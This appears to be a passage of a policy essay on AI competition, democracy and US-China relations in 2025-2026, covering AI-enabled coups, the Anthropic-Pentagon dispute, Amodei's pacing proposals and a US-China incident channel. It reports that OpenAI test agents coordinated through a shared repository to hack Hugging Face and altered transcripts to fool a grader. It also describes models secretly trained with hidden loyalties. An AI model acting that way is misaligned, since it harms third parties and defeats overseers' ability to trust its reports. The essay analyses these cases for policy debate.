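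That research covers networks and cameras. Language models could have subtler effects, because users who ask a Chinese model about politics get refusals or the Communist Party's version of events. But a state that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and run it without Beijing's knowledge. Relying on a Chinese company's online service is riskier, since the company can change the answers at any time. There is still no good study of whether adopting Chinese language models changes how a country is governed, and they have been widely used for only about two years.

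### Power inside the leading democracy

The three dangers described so far mostly affect people outside the United States. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power in a country that is currently a democracy. They identify three routes:

1. *Open loyalty.* A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. An illegal order no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse it.
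2. *Secret loyalty.* A company's leaders, or a few of its engineers, train a model that appears to follow the law but serves them. The model helps build its successors and passes the loyalty on, and armies and ministries later adopt these systems without knowing.
3. *Exclusive access.* A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, hack opponents, persuade the public or design weapons while everyone else has weaker systems.

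These advantages could lead to a conventional military coup, or to a company building its own forces. An elected leader could also use them to gradually dismantle courts, elections and the press. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way, so plotters wouldn't need to automate a whole army.

Competition with China makes each route easier. It gives the government a reason to automate the army quickly and to keep its most advanced systems secret. It also strengthens the case for Aschenbrenner's single national project, which would give a few hundred people access to AI that nobody else had. Amodei supports arming democracies with AI but warns that such tools need few people to operate and could get round the usual safeguards. He fears having too few "fingers on the button".

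No army has yet replaced enough of its people with AI for the first route to work. Coups in rich, long-established democracies have also been very rare, and an AI-enabled coup would have to overcome whatever has protected them. But democracies more often decline because elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power. America's V-Dem score fell in 2025 without any AI coup, and a leader already escaping the control of Congress would be better placed to misuse AI.

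### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company could limit its own government's use of AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

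On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two separate laws to bar Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, and in August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one of the laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

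On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the courts could differ because the first law covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might interfere with a system. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. It accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company could not access the model after delivery.

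Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that an operation the Pentagon might carry out would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate in combat. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

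The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a company that could veto military operations would have a great deal of power. Anthropic argues that the law has not kept up with AI. For example, Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public places. Sorting through the recordings was once impractical, but AI could use them to estimate the loyalty of most citizens. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this unless Congress has banned it.

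The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, after the appeals ruling, the government could use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency says it needs. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to build models that refuse less, and such models make the first coup route easier. But Anthropic could sue, an option Tencent did not have when the Communist Party objected to its chatbots. Anthropic won in one court and kept operating throughout.

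The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Anthropic supplied Claude to classified networks through Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. The article accepts that this is consistent with Amodei's red lines but argues that his products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

### Whether less competition would be worse

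Amodei argues that losing to an authoritarian state would be worse than all these dangers. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so he fears that whoever leads when this process speeds up could become impossible to catch. Only defenders with similarly powerful AI could stop drones, hackers and propaganda backed by powerful AI. An authoritarian state with such a lead could then repress its own people, overpower other states and spread the same system to them.

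The record of Chinese surveillance exports supports part of Amodei's argument, but it is less clear that China would take the lead if democracies competed less. China is well behind in compute but has far more factories and electricity, and nobody knows how quickly it could catch up with unlimited access to American chips. Amodei's argument is strong against democracies stopping alone but weaker against an agreement that limits both sides and lets each verify the other's compliance, because then neither would gain the lead he fears.

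A democratic lead in AI would not by itself free anyone in China. The United States contained the Soviet Union for four decades while the Soviet secret police went on arresting dissidents. Amodei accepts that if no power could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population. He hopes a dominant coalition could limit such abuses inside autocracies, but he does not explain how it would do so without applying the pressure that rulers use to justify repression.

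Some ways for democracies to compete also carry more risk than others. Keeping advanced chips from China seems to have added little to repression there, whereas supplying Gulf monarchies without conditions and removing limits on the American military could do more harm. The United States could restrict chips without doing either of the others, but people have cited the fear of losing to China to argue for all three.

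### Safeguards

*Conditions on membership* would address the danger of arming friendly autocracies. Countries in central and eastern Europe strengthened their courts and minority rights to join the EU because membership was worth so much. But Hungary weakened its courts and press after joining in 2004, and the EU struggled to respond because it cannot expel a member. Conditions on access to AI could work better because a coalition could check compliance each year before supplying new chips. The United States would have to be willing to refuse access to a repressive government even if it threatened to buy from China, and it has not yet done so.

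*Domestic limits on state use* would address the danger in the leading country. Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, and wants new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He also suggests giving other branches of government direct oversight of autonomous weapons. These limits need no agreement with China, and unlike a contract they bind every supplier. But a government can evade them for years by acting in secret. American intelligence agencies secretly collected the phone records of millions of citizens in bulk until Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. A federal appeals court found it illegal in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. With AI, a government might do much more damage before anyone leaked its plans.

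Having several independent developers would make it harder for one company to build a secret loyalty into the nation's AI, because rivals' models could inspect one another and the army could buy from more than one company. Davidson and colleagues recommend spreading access to advanced AI in this way, along with independent audits and models trained to refuse to help with coups. Competition does less to restrain a government, which can turn to another company when one refuses. As Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon for all lawful uses, though it said its contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

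Independent developers also race each other, which is one reason Aschenbrenner wants to merge them. Pausing for safety might be easier for a merged project, but a president who wanted to misuse its AI would need to control only one organisation.

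## September to December 2026: calls to slow down and the US–China dialogue on AI

Supporters of a lead in AI had long said that it would provide leverage over China and time to make AI safe. The need for time became urgent in the summer of 2026. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) attacked another company during an OpenAI test, and AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. In September Amodei called for slower progress, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. If the United States used some of its lead to slow down for safety, it would have less of a lead to bargain with.

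### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, its internal benchmark for exploiting software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents ran in sealed-off computing environments, or sandboxes, but exchanged messages through a shared software repository. They then worked together to hack the model-sharing site Hugging Face and altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

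The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats it as a warning because nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess by the head of a rival company, though he adds that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

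His other reason is that AI now helps build the next generation of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that models wrote 80% of the company's code. Both figures come from Anthropic, and an eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress. But if the trend continues, developers will have less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

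Others had proposed slowing down before Amodei did. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They wanted to do it through international coordination, which Amodei listed last.

### Amodei's three steps

By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He doesn't want to halt training. His plan has three steps:

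1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. The team examines training as well as finished models, reports incidents and checks whether the company keeps its promises.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
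3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei says companies and governments need not take the steps "strictly in order", and that some may be much harder than others. This is a change from his 2024 entente proposal, in which the coalition would isolate its remaining adversaries before they accepted its terms. Under the new plan, safety talks with China could begin before democracies had agreed on anything.

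Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without slowing down much. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 was premature, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

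He also says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. The claim about companies is plausible, since American companies that slowed down together would keep their relative positions. Whether America would keep its lead depends on what China does.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

Suppose the best American models are eight months ahead of China's, which is close to the independent estimates. Call the lead *L*, and let *r* and *f* be the American and Chinese rates of progress as shares of the normal rate. If the United States slows down and China is faster, China catches up after *T* months:

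*T* = *L* ÷ (*f* − *r*)

By then, the United States has delayed its own progress by *D* months:

*D* = (1 − *r*) × *T*

If American developers go at half speed and China does not slow down, China catches up in 8 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 16 months. In that time American developers make 8 months of progress, a delay of 8 months. If they stop completely, China catches up in 8 months, and the delay is again 8 months. No slowdown can give a country more delay than the length of its lead unless its rival slows down too.

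| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until China catches up | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 8 | 8 |
| Half | Normal | 16 | 8 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 32 | 16 |
| Half | One and a half times | 8 | 4 |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

The year or two that Amodei wants is not possible in the first two cases. The third could apply if China depends heavily on copying American models, or if tighter chip controls have slowed it. In the fourth, American rules restrict the use of AI in AI research while Chinese developers use it freely. The last case requires an agreement that both sides keep.

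In every case except the last, the United States has no lead left at the end. If it wanted to keep a three-month lead as leverage, and China continued at its normal speed, it could delay by only five months. A government following Amodei's earlier plan would therefore have to decide how much bargaining power to give up for safety.

The calculation leaves out a company's choice between slowing training and delaying releases. A developer could delay releasing a model while still training its successor, which would protect customers without shortening the lead. But delaying releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

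### The second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) keeps all three steps and describes the third as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei welcomes the channel for incidents that the White House and China had agreed on by then, and still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

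The export controls fit this calculation because they would slow China while American companies were being careful. But they also make the offer to cooperate on safety less attractive to Beijing, because it would be working with a government that was trying to keep China behind.

The main addition is an outline for an American law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of the most advanced development, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people directing the work.

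The speed limits would make the lead-first order harder to follow, because they would slow the AI-driven research that Anthropic, in *2028*, had counted on to widen the lead. Amodei seems to accept that drawback, but he would also need China to restrain itself, or the United States might end up in the fourth case in the table.

The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy as a whole. Anthropic says it stays near the front to pull competitors towards safer practices. Zvi answers that this also pulls them towards superintelligence faster, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but thinks it works less well.

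### Replies from industry, governments and critics

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September essay, and that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His reply assumes that the winner can control its AI, an assumption Tegmark had attacked in 2024.

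China's state-run *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and to keep China out of global governance. The first charge is partly fair, because Amodei openly wants to keep the chip controls. The second is weaker, because his third step would bring authoritarian governments into the talks. A newspaper's attack doesn't show what the Chinese government would accept. Minh Phương (2026) reports in *Trung Quốc* that on 13 November Wang Yi, the foreign minister, called for wider cooperation on AI while objecting to an overly broad idea of security.

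Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, since factories, energy, minerals and alliances would still matter. If AI became so powerful that they didn't, he questions whether the United States would still control it. Amodei could answer that pacing is meant to make control more likely, but this holds only if the research needed for control takes no longer than the delay he can get.

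Other critics focus on who would benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei had already called regulation of every leading American developer the most effective method, and "Part 2" goes further in that direction. On this point, the two are closer than Karpf's title suggests.

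The American Conservative raises the opposite concern, that regulation would create a cartel by imposing costs that only large companies can pay. This objection is stronger against audits for everyone than against speed limits on the most advanced models, because few small companies train those models. The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

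Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But those supervisors answer to a public regulator, while Accenture would depend on Anthropic for a large contract. A Chinese government asked to trust American pacing would have even more reason to want inspectors the companies didn't choose.

### What the September summit agreed

The Chinese and US governments discussed AI during a round of trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, since the 2024 Geneva meeting had taken place outside it. Including AI in trade talks gives officials regular occasions to discuss it, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the talks on safety.

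The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version. Both versions provide for an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, another round of talks, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

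The US and Chinese governments differ over terminology. The White House said the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". Neither government promised to limit AI training, share chips or admit inspectors.

The incident channel was the most practical result, but its terms remained vague. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen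 after an alert.

Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given some idea of the channel's purpose, mentioning agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). If a swarm like OpenAI's attacked a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might mistake it for an American government operation, and a quick message could prevent retaliation.

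However, a warning cannot go out until the developer has identified the incident. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Governments would need companies to detect incidents sooner and report them at once. They would also have to decide how much to disclose, since a rival could learn from a full account of an accident what an unreleased model can do.

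### Whether the November exchange took place

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgment. He said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, but that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

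It is unclear whether the AI dialogue then took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes described it as still to come, and English-language reports of the Shenzhen summit two days later mention no separate session, delegates or joint text. A different event, the US–China Political Dialogue, took place in Beijing on 12 November, but Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes it as a general discussion among party representatives, officials, business people and scholars. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is not publicly known whether their governments count that as the promised exchange or held another one without announcing it.

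Bessent, giving the American account of Shenzhen on 20 November, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This is new and covers far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, although it is at least as vague.

Chinese accounts are more cautious. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry said much the same and mentioned no specific limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The evidence for the military agreement therefore comes mainly from American officials.

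Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If one approval at the start is enough, an army could use thousands of autonomous drones and still claim to comply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that seven weeks before the summit, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

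Trump's position changed within days. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his opposition to global regulation. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules that would not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He may oppose a global regulator but still accept a deal between the two powers.

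### The order governments are following

The American government is trying to keep its lead in AI while taking early steps toward working with China on it. Its new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. When an interviewer asked how the two policies fit together, Bessent called competition and military safeguards "very different" matters and said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead."

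The exchange of benefits for rules that Amodei and Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 has still not happened. Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week that Xi, by Bessent's account, accepted a rule on military AI. Chips might also be a weak incentive, since Bessent said there were still few Chinese orders for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

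Supporters of either order can cite the autumn's results as evidence. Anthropic could say that China is talking because it is behind. Advocates of joint rules can reply that the two governments agreed to talk when Chinese models were only months behind, and that the July attack gave both something to fear regardless of which country was ahead. Like the agreements of 2024, the autumn's agreements required too little of the two governments to show which side is right.

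Coordination among democracies, Amodei's second step, has hardly begun outside the United States. Six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September. After they met officials on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The companies also promised a timetable for technical controls to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. The timetable is a direct response to the July attack, but the statement does not limit how fast the companies may advance.

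IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification. Neither proposal requires the United States to give up its lead or China to accept a permanent disadvantage. Verification would make it possible for both sides to slow down later, which is the last case in the table.

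Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that their trade truce expires on 10 January and that Washington accuses Beijing of failing to ease supplies of rare earths as promised. The presidents will have to divide their attention between that dispute and any detailed talks on AI guardrails.
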